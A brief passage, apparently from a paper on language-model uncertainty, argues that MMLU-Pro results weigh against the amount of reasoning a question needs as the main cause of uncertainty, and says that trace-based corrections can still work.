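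The amount of reasoning a question requires is another proposed cause of uncertainty that topic data can test, and the MMLU-Pro results are evidence against it being the main one. These results are compatible with the success of corrections based on the reasoning trace, because a trace can show that a model is uncertain between answers even when the question needs only one step.
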